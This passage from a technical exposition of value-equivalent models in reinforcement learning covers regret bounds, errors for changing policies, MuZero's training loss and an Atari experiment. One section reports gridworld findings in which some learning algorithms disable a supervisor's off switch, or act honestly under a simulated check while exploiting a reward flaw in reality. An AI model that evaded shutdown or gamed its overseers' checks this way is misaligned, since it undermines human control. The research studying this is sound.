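4. Compute the best policy for the simplified version and follow it for one episode.
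5. Update the beliefs with the observed states and rewards.

The agent can do this without knowing the true value functions, because it computes the distortion between environments it considers possible and can calculate every value in each of them.

Regret is the total amount by which the agent falls short of optimal play. For K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1, Arumugam and Van Roy prove that the expected regret under the agent's initial beliefs is at most

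√(Γ K R(D)) + 2KH√D

where R(D) is computed from the initial beliefs. Γ is an upper limit on the information ratio, which is the squared expected regret in an episode, measured against the simplified environment, divided by the information that the episode provides about it. The square-root term is the cost of learning the simplified environment. The other term is the cost of having simplified, and it comes from the same argument as the 2ε bound. In each episode, the model may undervalue the best policy by H√D and overvalue the chosen one by H√D. H plays the part that 1/(1 − γ) plays in a discounted problem.

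The sum makes the trade-off explicit. Suppose that H = 10 and Γ = 100, that an exact model requires 1,000 units of information, and that one with D = 0.0001 requires only 100. Dividing the bound by K gives the average regret per episode:

| Episodes | Exact target | Approximate target |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.16 | 1.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The approximate target has the better guarantee until the agent has played more than a million episodes. After that, the permanent loss of up to 0.2 per episode outweighs the savings in learning. If the designer knows how much information the agent can store, they can instead set D to the smallest distortion that this capacity allows. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) applies the same method to decision-makers with limited mental capacity and argues that they can plausibly plan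 only with approximately value-equivalent models.

As with AVE, the guarantee depends on Π and V. Π must contain every deterministic policy, and V must contain the value functions of all policies built from Π, including those that switch from one member of Π to another between steps. Shrinking either set never increases the information the agent needs, but the regret bound no longer applies if the sets are too small.

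Arumugam and Van Roy suggest that, with the smallest permitted sets, their agent aims for an approximately proper value equivalent model. Their distortion measure is stricter, because it tests each policy on every other policy's value function as well as its own. The two-state model in which continuing gives a reward of 1.455 and ends the episode has an error of about 0.2 on one of these extra tests, which gives a distortion of about 0.04. At D = 0.01, the algorithm would treat this model as too inaccurate, even though planning with it produces an optimal policy.

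A second version of the algorithm drops Π and V and measures distortion by the error in optimal action values, the value of taking an action and behaving optimally afterwards. For environments with finitely many states and an exact target, this reduces the regret bound by a factor of about √(|S|/H), ignoring logarithmic factors. With |S| = 10,000 states and episodes of H = 100 steps, the bound is about ten times smaller.

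These results are theoretical, and Arumugam and Van Roy report no experiments. They assume that the information ratio has an upper limit and leave the proof to later work. They describe three open obstacles to running the algorithm on a large problem: representing the agent's uncertainty well, computing the best simplification, and finding a planner that can solve each simplified environment.

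## When the agent's policy leaves the set

Every guarantee so far covers only the policies in Π, plus those that order-one tests reach by combination. In 2021, Grimm and colleagues left guarantees for arbitrary sets of policies to future work, and *Approximate Value Equivalence* did not supply them. Yet an agent can easily end up with behaviour that its designer did not include in Π:

- It improves its policy, and the new policy was not in Π.
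- It adds random actions in order to explore.
- It follows one policy for a while and then another, as a learning agent does.
- Something outside it, such as a supervisor or a faulty motor, replaces some of the actions it chooses.

A larger Π deals with only some of these cases. Π_det contains every deterministic policy that planning could produce, and Π_all also contains the noisy ones. A policy that changes over time is outside even Π_all. When something replaces the agent's actions, the resulting behaviour may well be in Π_all, but the agent may be evaluating a different policy from the one it carries out.

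The bound for nearby policies, the results on changing policies and the gripper example below are new derivations. The closest published results appear alongside them.

### Improved policies

Planning tends to pick out the policies that a model overvalues. Suppose 100 policies outside Π all have a true value of 1, and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the model's 100 estimates will be about 1.5 on average, and the agent will choose that policy but get only 1. This can happen even if the model is exactly right about every policy in Π.

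*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) calls this "simulator exploitation" and proposes training the model in a game against an adversary. The adversary searches Π for the policy whose value in the model is furthest from its value in the environment, and the model is then trained to reduce that gap. In terms of approximate value equivalence, the game minimises ε for M^∞(Π; ε), except that it measures each policy's value from the agent's usual starting states rather than from every state.

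To search for the worst policy when Π is large, Dann and colleagues replace the exact gap with the error that a critic function detects in single steps of the model. The search then becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the adversary's reward at each step is that error. They report that this approach cut prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and that policies trained only in the resulting simulators came close to the best performance in the real environment. The method still needs data from the environment about the policies the adversary proposes, so it suits a designer who can keep collecting data better than one who has only a fixed dataset.

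### Policies close to a member of Π

If the designer cannot test the new policy, it may help to know that the policy is close to one the model evaluates accurately. Let π be a policy in Π whose value in the model is within ε of its true value, and let μ be the new policy. If both policies choose an action in the same state, with their random choices matched as closely as possible, the probability that they choose different actions is the total-variation distance between them in that state. Let δ be the largest such distance in any state, and suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1 in both the model and the environment.

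Start both policies from the same state in the environment. Until they first choose different actions, they can visit the same states and collect the same rewards. The probability that the first difference comes at step t is at most δ. From then on, each policy's remaining rewards are worth between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), discounted by γ^t. The values of π and μ therefore differ by at most

δ/(1 − γ) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ)²

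The same argument holds inside the model, where the values of the two policies also differ by at most δ/(1 − γ)². To get from μ's value in the model to its value in the environment, one can go from μ to π in the model, from the model to the environment for π, and from π back to μ in the environment. Adding the three gaps gives

|ṽ_μ − v_μ| ≤ ε + 2δ/(1 − γ)²

This bound is weak. At γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 2, and no policy can be worth more than 10. At δ = 0.05, the term reaches 10, so the bound guarantees nothing. At γ = 0.99, this happens at δ = 0.005.

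Because the first difference can happen only once, the bound can be lowered, but only from 2 to about 1.83. The following example shows that it can't be improved dramatically. Suppose that Π contains only "always a", where action a gives a reward of 0.5 and leaves the agent where it is. Action b gives no reward and leads to a state with no reward forever, but in the model it gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state with a reward of 1 forever. The model gives "always a" its correct value of 5. A policy that takes b with probability 0.01 has a value of about 4.54 in the environment and 5.46 in the model. The error of 0.92 is almost half of the simpler bound of 2.

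δ is also a poor measure of the distance between deterministic policies. If μ and π differ in even one state, they always choose different actions there, so δ = 1 and the second term is 200. Changing the action in one remote corner of a 104-square grid therefore counts as the greatest possible distance. One could replace δ with a measure of how soon the agent reaches the changed state. If that takes at least 20 steps, the change can alter the value by at most 0.9²⁰/(1 − 0.9) ≈ 1.2. But a model that gives correct values can still allow impossible shortcuts, such as the diagonal moves in the four-room experiment, so the agent may reach the state much sooner in the model than in the environment. The designer would have to check the number of steps in both.

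### Exploration noise

Many agents explore by usually taking the action they consider best and occasionally picking one at random. With four actions and a 10% chance of a random pick, the agent deviates from its usual choice 7.5% of the time, since one in four random picks is that same choice. At γ = 0.9, the bound for nearby policies is already useless at this rate of deviation.

Actual errors can be far smaller than the general bound. The two-state model in which continuing gives a reward of 1.455 and ends the episode is exact for Π_det. An agent that continues by default but picks between the two actions at random 10% of the time continues with probability 0.95. Its value is about 1.415 in the environment and 1.432 in the model, an error of 0.017. The general bound is larger because it must also cover problems with traps, which this one doesn't have.

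A model that gives every deterministic policy its true value can still misvalue stochastic stationary policies, so exploration noise can lead an agent to a policy that a model in M^∞(Π_det) values wrongly. Dann and colleagues claim that this cannot happen, but their proof treats the discounted number of times that an agent takes each action in each state as a linear function of the policy's action probabilities. It is not linear, because the probabilities multiply over repeated visits. The three-state example by Grimm and colleagues is a counterexample, since its model misvalues only stochastic policies. The rewards in that model are all correct, so the claim fails even if the rewards are known, as Dann and colleagues assume. Including the noisy policies in Π avoids this problem if the agent will need their values.

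### Related bounds and methods

Similar bounds for nearby policies exist for models that predict transitions. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) includes a lemma that if the one-step probabilities of two processes differ by at most δ, then after t steps their probabilities of being in any given set of states differ by at most tδ. Weighting tδ by γ^t and summing over all steps gives γδ/(1 − γ)², so the square of 1/(1 − γ) appears here too. The square arises because a deviation can happen at any step and can affect every later step.

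*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (2020) uses the resulting bound on returns to justify a training method. The bound depends on the model's error in predicting the next state, averaged over the states that the behaviour policy visits, and on the largest total-variation distance between the new policy and the behaviour policy. If a new policy improves the return in the model by more than the error these two quantities allow, it also improves the true return. The method therefore starts with a policy that imitates the recorded behaviour and limits each update to a small change.

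*VPFlow* (2026), a method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, combines this caution with value equivalence. Its model only has to predict representations with the right values. The method improves the policy by maximising the value the model predicts, with a penalty that keeps the policy close to the data. The derivation above supports such a penalty in principle, but also shows how close the policies would have to be for a guarantee.

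*Trust the Model When It Is Confident* (2020) removes the need for a nearby policy. Its bound uses the model's prediction error at the states and actions that the new policy visits inside the model. This error cannot in general be measured from recorded data, and it can grow large over long imagined sequences, so the paper proposes using the model only where its error is small.

That bound is badly suited to value-equivalent models because it penalises every wrong transition. In the earlier example, the model is correct except that an irrelevant light always turns green, and the total-variation distance between its predictions and the truth is 0.5 at every step. With a largest reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound allows an error of 2/(1 − 0.9) × 0.5 × 9 = 90, even though the model still gives every policy that ignores the light its true value. A useful bound for these models has to measure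 errors in value, which again requires knowing which policies the model evaluates correctly.

### Policies that change over time

Suppose the designer manages to include every stationary policy in Π. A model can still be wrong about an agent that changes its policy. The two-state model below, which appeared earlier as an example of errors that cancel, gives every stationary policy its true value:

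- finishing pays 0.55 and returns to "open" with probability 0.5
- continuing pays 0.44 and returns to "open" with probability 0.775

| Behaviour from "open" | Value in the environment | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always finish | 1 | 1 |
| Always continue | 1.455 | 1.455 |
| Finish once, then always continue | 1 | 1.205 |
| Continue once, then always finish | 1.25 | 1.1375 |

In the environment, an agent that finishes once can never continue, so its value is 1. In the model, it is back in "open" half the time, and its value is 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.455 ≈ 1.205. For the opposite switch, the value is 0.8 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.25 in the environment and 0.44 + 0.9 × 0.775 × 1 = 1.1375 in the model. The two errors have opposite signs and are large enough to reverse the order, so an agent using this model to choose between the two switches would pick the worse one, even though the model is exact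 for all stationary policies.

The planning guarantee holds despite this. In both the environment and the model, some stationary policy is at least as good as any non-stationary one, so an agent that is free to pick any policy ends up with an optimal one. Some kinds of non-stationary behaviour also cause no errors. For example, if an agent flips a coin once to choose between two stationary policies and then keeps to its choice, its value in the model is the average of two correct values.

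The model's Bellman operator shows where the errors come from. For any guess v that puts "end" at 0, and for every policy,

T̃_π v = 0.45 v + 0.55 T_π v

So an update in the model moves the guess only 55% as far as an update in the environment. If the environment's update leaves a guess unchanged, the model's does too, which is why all the stationary values agree. But the value of a one-step switch comes from applying a single update to another policy's value function. For "finish once, then always continue", the environment's update lowers 1.455 to 1, while the model's lowers it only to 1.205.

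The idea of stretching time while preserving values is much older than value equivalence. *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains*, an operations research paper from 1975, considers several ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. *Uniformization for semi-Markov decision processes under stationary policies* (Beutler and Ross, 2016, first printed in 1987) describes a failure much like the one in the table. Uniformization converts a process with varying times between decisions into one that runs in regular steps. This preserves the average reward of every deterministic policy, but it adds moments at which a stochastic policy chooses its action again, which can change that policy's average reward. Beutler and Ross generalise the method to remove the discrepancy. In the two-state model, the added moments are the extra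 returns to "open", which give a changing policy opportunities to switch that it would not have in the environment.

### The sign and the size of an advantage

The advantage of an action a in state s under a policy π is the expected return from taking a once and then following π, minus the expected return from following π from the start. If the advantage is positive, switching to a in s would improve the policy. Under any model in M^∞(Π_all), every advantage has the right sign but can have the wrong size.

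To see this, let π′ be the policy that takes a at every visit to s and otherwise behaves like π. An agent that switches from π to π′ gains the advantage A once for each visit to s, with later visits discounted. If N is the expected discounted number of visits to s under π′, counting the present one, then

v_π′(s) − v_π(s) = N × A

N is at least 1, because the agent starts in s, and at most 1/(1 − γ). The same equation holds in the model, with its own number of visits Ñ and advantage Ã. Both policies are stationary, so the model gives both their true values, and the left side is the same. Therefore

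Ñ × Ã = N × A

Since N and Ñ are both positive, A and Ã have the same sign. Their sizes differ by the factor N/Ñ, which this argument restricts only to the range from 1 − γ to 1/(1 − γ).

In the two-state example, let π be "always continue" and let a be finishing. Finishing has an advantage of 1 − 1.455 = −0.455 in the environment, where N = 1. In the model, the agent keeps returning to "open", so Ñ = 1/(1 − 0.45) ≈ 1.82 and the advantage is −0.25. Multiplying each advantage by its number of visits gives −0.455 in both cases.

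If π is deterministic, π′ is too, so a model in M^∞(Π_det) also gives the right signs for deterministic policies. But the factor can then differ from one action to another. Suppose the two-state example has a third action that gives a reward of 1.3 and ends the episode, and that the model represents this action correctly. In the environment, the third action has an advantage of 0.3 over "always finish", and continuing has an advantage of 0.25. In the model where continuing gives a reward of 1.455 and ends the episode, continuing has an advantage of 0.455. One round of policy improvement would choose the third action in the environment and "continue" in the model, though both actions improve on "always finish".

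Including the stochastic policies rules out such a reversal. A policy that mixes two actions at s has a value between those of "always take the first" and "always take the second", and its position between them depends on the ratio of their values of N. For the coin flip in the two-state example, the weights are 1 for finishing and 1/1.82 = 0.55 for continuing, which gives (1 + 0.55 × 1.455)/1.55 ≈ 1.161. A model that gives all the mixtures their correct values must therefore have the same ratio as the environment, unless the two actions have equal value. All the advantages in a state then differ between the model and the environment by a common factor, so their order stays the same.

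So an agent that uses advantages only to decide which action is better is unaffected, but one that uses their sizes may do worse. For example, some learning methods change a policy in proportion to the advantage, and they would learn at the wrong speed in some states. An agent that incurs a penalty of 0.2 for changing its behaviour for one step would make the change for a true gain of 0.25 but not for a gain of 0.1375.

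### How much a learning agent's changes matter

Most learning agents do not switch policies at every step. If an agent follows π for n more steps and then changes to π′ for good, its value is v_π′ updated n times under π. In both the environment and the model, these updates approach v_π, so the model's error is at most 2γⁿ times the largest difference between the values of the two policies. At γ = 0.9 and n = 100, this bound is about 0.00005 times that difference.

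The error is therefore concentrated just before each change. The table shows an agent that continues n times, if it gets the chance, and then always finishes:

| Steps before the switch | Environment | Model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.250 | 1.138 | 0.113 |
| 2 | 1.363 | 1.233 | 0.129 |
| 5 | 1.446 | 1.379 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 1.454 | 1.442 | 0.012 |

Errors of this kind will be rare if the agent revises its policy every few thousand steps, but they may occur constantly if it replans at every step. With a discount factor closer to 1, the errors begin more steps before the switch.

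Testing a model on one-step switches ensures that it values them correctly. Following π′ for one step and π from then on has the value T_π′ v_π, and M^1(Π, V_Π) requires the model to match this value for every pair of policies in Π. This class lies inside M^∞(Π), so the model also gives the correct value for following any single policy in Π throughout. The stretched two-state model fails the test because its update gives 1.205 and the environment's gives 1. If Π includes, for each action, the policy that always takes it, a model that passes the test also gives advantages of the correct size for every policy in Π.

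Two policy switches in a row require a stronger test. After one switch, the function T_π′ v_π may not be the value function of any policy in Π, so the test need not cover a further update of it. If we add all such functions to V, then their updates, and so on, a model that passes the test is correct for any sequence of policies from Π, but fewer models pass. Arumugam and Van Roy's regret bound relies on a similar condition.

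### Facts about the agent itself

A model may also omit a fact because no policy in Π depends on it. For example, a robot's gripper may be either sound (y = 0) or worn (y = 1). At each step, a sound gripper wears out with probability 0.1, whatever the robot does, and a worn gripper never recovers. The robot can do a light lift, which earns a reward of 0.5 in either condition, or a heavy lift, which earns 1 with a sound gripper and −1 with a worn one.

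Suppose no policy in Π uses the heavy lift. Light lifting has value 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 whether or not the gripper is worn, so y is superfluous in the sense described earlier. A model with the right rewards can hold y constant, so that a sound gripper never becomes worn, and still belong to M^∞(Π).

Now let the robot consider always doing the heavy lift. In the frozen model, this pays 1 at every step and is worth 10. In the environment, a worn gripper is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10 under this policy. The value x of a sound one satisfies

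x = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9x + 0.1 × (−10)) = 0.1 + 0.81x

which gives x = 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.53. The model overstates the policy's value by almost 9.5.

How much harm this does depends on whether the robot can see the wear and react to it:

| Policy, starting with a sound gripper | Model | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Always light | 5 | 5 |
| Always heavy | 10 | 0.53 |
| Heavy until worn, then light | 10 | 7.63 |

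A robot that sees the wear can follow the last policy, which is the best one available. Planning with the frozen model produces this policy, even though the model's prediction of 10 is too high, because the model also ranks the light lift higher when the gripper is worn. A robot that cannot see the wear, or has to commit to one kind of lift in advance, chooses the heavy lift and gets almost 4.5 less than it would from light lifting.

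Even a robot that sees the wear can choose a worse policy if it is able to prevent that wear. Suppose it can oil the gripper during each heavy lift, which lowers the reward to 0.9 but stops all wear. Oiling every time is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 in the environment, more than the 7.63 from letting the gripper wear out. In the frozen model, oiling only lowers the value from 10 to 9, so the robot never oils.

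The same reasoning applies to other facts about the agent. Suppose its operators will reset it at some point, but no policy in Π has a value that depends on whether the reset has happened. A model can then be wrong about when the reset comes, or leave it out, and still pass every test. The same is true of updates to the agent's parameters, if the model's state records them. An update usually changes the policy too, so the errors for changing policies also apply. The model may be right about the old and new policies separately but wrong about a period that includes both.

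A value-equivalent model can still capture such facts. The true model passes the same tests, and a training method may find the wear because it also predicts observations, or because the data make wear easy to learn. The definition allows the error under the current Π, but rules it out if Π includes policies for which y matters. If Π also contains "always heavy", the model must give that policy the value 0.53 when the gripper is sound and −10 when it is worn. With the rewards known, only a wear probability of 0.1 fits.

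If the model's rewards don't have to match the true ones, adding one policy to the set may not be enough. A model can keep y frozen and lower the reward for a heavy lift with a sound gripper to 0.053, which also adds up to 0.53 in total. It then gives "heavy until worn, then light" a value of 0.53 instead of 7.63, so the robot chooses light lifts. Π_det also contains "heavy until worn, then light", so the full guarantee excludes this model.

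Adding goals can have a similar effect to adding policies. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move a simulated arm to given positions, then recovered a transition model from the agents' value estimates. With only four goals, the model was accurate even for variables that no reward directly depended on. Policies trained inside it were close to optimal at a different task, reaching given angular velocities. The arm's velocity affects its position a moment later, and therefore the value of any policy for reaching a position. The gripper's wear does not affect the value of policies for light lifting, so adding goals that need only light lifts would not reveal it, but adding one that requires a heavy lift would.

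### Actions altered from outside

When something replaces the agent's actions, the agent can get a wrong value even from an accurate model, because it may use the model to evaluate the wrong policy. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) distinguishes the virtual policy, which the agent chooses, from the empirical policy, which its actions actually follow. The two may differ because of a supervisor who overrides the agent, damage, exploration noise, or compression of the policy to fit on limited hardware.

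Suppose an agent in the two-state example always chooses "continue", but a supervisor changes this to "finish" half the time. The virtual policy, always continuing, is worth 1.455, while the empirical policy, a coin flip between the two actions, is worth 1.161. A model in M^∞(Π_all) gives both values correctly, but the agent can't determine from the model which one applies. If the model is exact only for Π_det, the agent can get the wrong value even if it knows about the supervisor. For example, the model in which continuing gives a reward of 1.455 and ends the episode assigns the coin flip a value of 1.227.

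Langlois and Everitt show that common learning algorithms differ in which policy they evaluate. Q-learning estimates the value of each action assuming the agent will carry out the best action at every later step. Sarsa uses the agent's own next action, either the one it chose (virtual Sarsa) or the one that took place (empirical Sarsa). Evolution strategies try out whole policies and compare their total rewards. All of these algorithms learn without a model, but a planner faces the same choice of which policy to evaluate.

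The algorithms were tested in two small gridworlds. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random.

| Algorithm | What it evaluates | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best policy, as if nothing altered its actions | No | Yes |
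| Virtual Sarsa | The virtual policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The chosen action now, the empirical policy afterwards | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | The empirical policy throughout | Yes | No |

The algorithms that ignore the supervisor also ignore the effects of the whisky, because in both cases they evaluate a policy that the agent will not be able to carry out. Whether that is desirable depends on what stops the agent from carrying it out. A designer may want an agent to disregard interruptions but take account of damage to itself.

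Empirical Sarsa mixes the two policies, and its equations may have no solution at all. It treats the current action as if it were certain to take place and expects interference only later. A third environment makes the consequences visible. The agent chooses between doing a task in simulation and doing it in reality, where it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

| | Complete | Exploit |
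|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

When the agent enters reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives a reward of −3. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa valued exploiting the flaw in reality at 3, so they chose reality and tried to exploit it, even though the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa predicted the −3, so it chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there for a reward of 1. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest actual reward, which completes the task without exploiting the flaw in simulation but exploits it in reality. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs.

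A designer can sometimes make the two policies the same by recording the action the agent chose instead of the one that took place. The supervisor's interference then becomes part of the environment's transitions. In the two-state example, choosing "continue" would give an average reward of 0.9 and lead back to "open" with probability 0.25, and "always continue" would have its actual value of 1.161. A model that is value equivalent to this altered environment has all the usual guarantees.

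Langlois and Everitt point out that this works only if the interference depends on nothing but the state and what the policy does in that state. The supervisor in the third environment looks at what the policy would do in simulation before deciding what happens in reality. The result of "exploit in reality" therefore depends on the rest of the policy, so no fixed reward and transition probability could describe it.

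## How MuZero's training relates to proper value equivalence

Designers rarely specify a set of policies for a learned model, so its training data and loss determine which policies it evaluates correctly. MuZero is the main test case because in 2021 Grimm and colleagues derived a link between its loss and proper value equivalence, but that link covers far fewer policies than the planning guarantee requires.

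### How MuZero plans and learns

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe a program that learns board games and Atari video games without knowing their rules. Its model consists of three functions, which neural networks compute:

1. The representation function turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. In Atari, its input is the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them.
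2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a reward and the next hidden state. It is deterministic.
3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a value and a policy, meaning a probability for each action.

MuZero chooses each action by running Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures. Each simulation starts from the current hidden state and works down the tree. At each state, it takes the action with the highest score, which is the average return found so far plus a bonus for actions that the predicted policy favours and the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches an action with no stored result, it calls the dynamics function and the prediction function once each, adds the new hidden state to the tree, and uses the predicted value to update the averages along its path. After 800 simulations in board games,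 or 50 in Atari, MuZero picks an action according to how often the search tried each one.

For training, MuZero encodes an observation from a recorded game, feeds the next five recorded actions through the dynamics function, and compares its predictions along the way with three targets:

| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward the agent received |
| Value | In Atari, ten discounted rewards plus the search's discounted value estimate for the state reached; in board games, the final result |
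| Policy | How often the search tried each action |

No term in the loss compares a predicted state with an observed one. Suppose a recorded agent in the two-state example continues, returns to "open", continues again and reaches "end". The loss depends on whether the model predicts two rewards of 0.8 and suitable values and policies, not on whether the hidden state after the first action resembles the one that encodes "open". As Rawat points out, the transition probabilities have no explicit target.

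MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, even though AlphaZero used a perfect simulator of the rules. It also set a new record in Atari. These scores are only indirect evidence about the learned model, since MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, when it chose moves from the predicted policy alone.

### A loss for proper value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues turn the definition of proper value equivalence into a training loss by adding up the errors for the policies in Π:

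PVE loss = Σ over π in Π of ‖v_π − T̃_π^k v_π‖

Here ‖·‖ measures the size of a function, for example by its largest absolute value over all states. Because one test per policy is enough, as shown earlier, the loss is zero exactly when the model is proper value equivalent for Π, for any choice of k. Computing the loss also doesn't require the model's own value functions, which would change every time training changed the model.

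The size of a non-zero loss depends on k. In the two-state model whose only error is a return probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the loss for "always continue" is 0.131 at k = 1 and 0.178 at k = 2. As k grows, it approaches 0.205, the full error in the model's value.

The drawback is that the loss contains v_π, which the agent is still estimating. Grimm and colleagues prove an inequality that lets any function v stand in for it:

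‖v_π − T̃_π^k v_π‖ ≤ (γ^k + γ^n) ‖v_π − v‖ + ‖T_π^n v − T̃_π^k v‖

Each norm is the largest difference over states, and n, the number of updates in the environment, need not equal k. The proof bounds the distance from v_π to T̃_π^k v_π by the sum of three distances. The distance from v_π to T_π^n v is at most γ^n times the error in v, because each update in the environment multiplies that error by at most γ. The distance from T_π^n v to T̃_π^k v is the last term of the inequality. The distance from T̃_π^k v to T̃_π^k v_π is at most γ^k times the error in v.

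An agent can therefore train its model on unfinished estimates while it improves them. Suppose its current estimate for "always continue" is 1.4 instead of 1.455. With the same faulty model and k = n = 1, the right-hand side is 1.8 × 0.055 + 0.126 ≈ 0.224, compared with a true loss of 0.131. At k = n = 20, the right-hand side is about 0.218 and the true loss is about 0.205. The error in the estimate matters less after many updates because discounting shrinks it.

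### From MuZero's loss to the PVE loss

The derivation uses a simplified MuZero loss for a recorded sequence that starts at time t:

Σ from k = 0 to K of [ (V_{t+k} − v(z^k))² + (r_{t+k} − r̃(z^k))² ]

The model predicts K steps ahead, and z^k is its hidden state after k steps. The functions v and r̃ predict value and reward from that state. The observed reward is r_{t+k}, and the value target V_{t+k} combines n observed rewards with the value estimate at the state reached after them. The policy that collected the data is π.

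1. Replace each squared difference between samples with the squared difference between their averages, given the starting state. This can only lower the total.
2. Drop all the value terms except the first and the last. The first is the gap between the value estimate and its own n-step target. The last is the error in the value that the model predicts K steps ahead.
3. Apply the inequality above with K updates in the model and K + n in the environment. This bounds the PVE loss by the error in v, the model's error in predicted value after K steps, and its errors in reward along the way.
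4. Bound the error in v by the gap from step 2, divided by 1 − γ^n. Every term that now limits the PVE loss also appears in the MuZero loss.

Squaring and collecting the terms gives

(PVE loss for π alone)² ≤ C × average MuZero loss

where C is a constant. If the right-hand side goes to zero, the PVE loss does too.

Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation leaves out many details of MuZero:

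| In the derivation | In MuZero |
|---|---|
| Squared errors on single numbers | Squared errors in board games, but in Atari a loss on probabilities over 601 categories |
| No policy loss | A policy loss that trains the same networks |
| Value targets built from the value network's estimates | Targets built from the search's estimates |
| The largest value error is less than g times the average one | Nothing limits g |
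| States weighted by how often π visits them in the long run | Data from older policies too |

The assumption about g, which Grimm and colleagues call a modest smoothness assumption, can be hard to satisfy. The average error here is the root mean squared error. If the value estimate is wrong only in a state that accounts for one visit in 10,000, the average error is a hundredth of the largest error, so g must exceed 100. If π never visits that state, no g is large enough. In the two-state example, an agent that reaches "end" stays there forever, so the long-run weight on "open" is zero unless new episodes keep starting.

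The constant is large even in the best case. With MuZero's Atari settings (γ = 0.997, n = 10 and K = 5) and g at its minimum of about 1, the formula gives C ≈ 4,760. To guarantee a PVE loss below 1, the average MuZero loss would have to fall below about 0.0002. At g = 100, C exceeds 11 million. The result connects the two losses in principle but is little help in judging how accurate a trained model is.

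### One policy, action by action

The inequality covers only the policy currently collecting data, but the planning guarantee requires covering every deterministic policy. In the two-state example, an agent that always finishes can therefore keep a model that wrongly predicts no reward for continuing, because it never collects data on continuing.

MuZero's actual loss is stricter than the inequality suggests, because it compares each prediction with the result of the specific action recorded. The model in an earlier example had rewards of 1.2 for finishing and 0.6 for continuing, instead of 1 and 0.8. For an agent that flips a fair coin at "open", these errors cancel and the PVE loss is zero. They don't cancel in MuZero's loss, where the average squared error in the reward is 0.04. A second model, correct except for a reward of 0.7 for continuing, has an average squared error of only 0.005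 but a PVE loss of 0.05 at k = 1. MuZero's training would favour the second model, even though only the first is proper value equivalent for the coin flip. The second model is also better for planning, because it values always continuing at about 1.27, which is more than finishing.

If the policy takes each action with nonzero probability, then with enough data and capacity, the model learns the value of taking any single action and then following π. That is enough for one round of policy improvement. The same applies to sequences of up to K recorded actions if the environment is deterministic.

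When a game involves chance, a model can have zero loss and still give other policies the wrong value. Suppose a light turns red or green with equal probability at the start of a game, and the agent then earns 1 for pressing the button of the same colour and 0 otherwise. An agent that always presses the matching button earns 1 every time. A model given only the start of the game and the recorded actions can predict a reward of 1 after either button. Its loss is zero, and it gives this agent's policy the right value. But it also predicts that always pressing red would earn 1, when the true average is 0.5. The error arises because the recorded actions depend on the light's colour, which a policy of always pressing red ignores.

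### Adding past policies

Since training on every deterministic policy is impractical, Grimm and colleagues proposed using the agent's past policies. They periodically stored the parts of the network that compute the policy and value from a hidden state. They added a value loss for each stored pair, so the model also had to support accurate values for older policies.

The rewards in the data came from the current policy, so the value targets needed a correction. V-trace, an existing method, corrects them by giving more weight to recorded actions that the stored policy would have taken more often than the current one, and less weight to the others. It caps these weights to limit noise, which can leave the target between the values of the two policies. Reweighting also cannot show the result of an action that the current policy never takes.

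The test covered 57 Atari games, with three runs of each version and 500 million frames of play per game. The original MuZero had used 20 billion frames. The test used no replay buffer, the store of past games from which MuZero normally trains, so that the baseline learned only from current data.

On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median over the 57 games was about 486% for the baseline and 503% with past policies. These medians come from combining the final scores in the paper with the random and human scores that Schrittwieser and colleagues list, since the paper shows the median only as a plot. The modified version scored higher in 32 games, lower in 21, and the same after rounding in four. Some differences were large in each direction:

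| Game | Baseline | With past policies |
|---|---|---|
| Road Runner | 151,639 | 571,829 |
| Seaquest | 27,530 | 141,725 |
| Wizard of Wor | 79,425 | 54,093 |
| Robotank | 53 | 25 |

Grimm and colleagues describe the improvement as small but significant (p = 0.044 in a test on the paired scores). This result is modest evidence for the theory. They tuned the buffer's size and update frequency on Ms. Pac-Man, one of the 57 games, so the modified version had some tuning that the baseline lacked. Extra prediction tasks can also help a network learn useful features for reasons unrelated to value equivalence. The experiment measured game scores, not whether the models had become more accurate about older policies.

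### What replayed data adds

Grimm and colleagues suggest that an ordinary replay buffer may bring some of the same benefits. In Atari, the original MuZero kept the latest 125,000 sequences of 200 moves, so its data came from many versions of the policy. In the two-state example, an agent that had switched from finishing to continuing would still have records of finishing, and training on them would preserve what its model had learned about that action.

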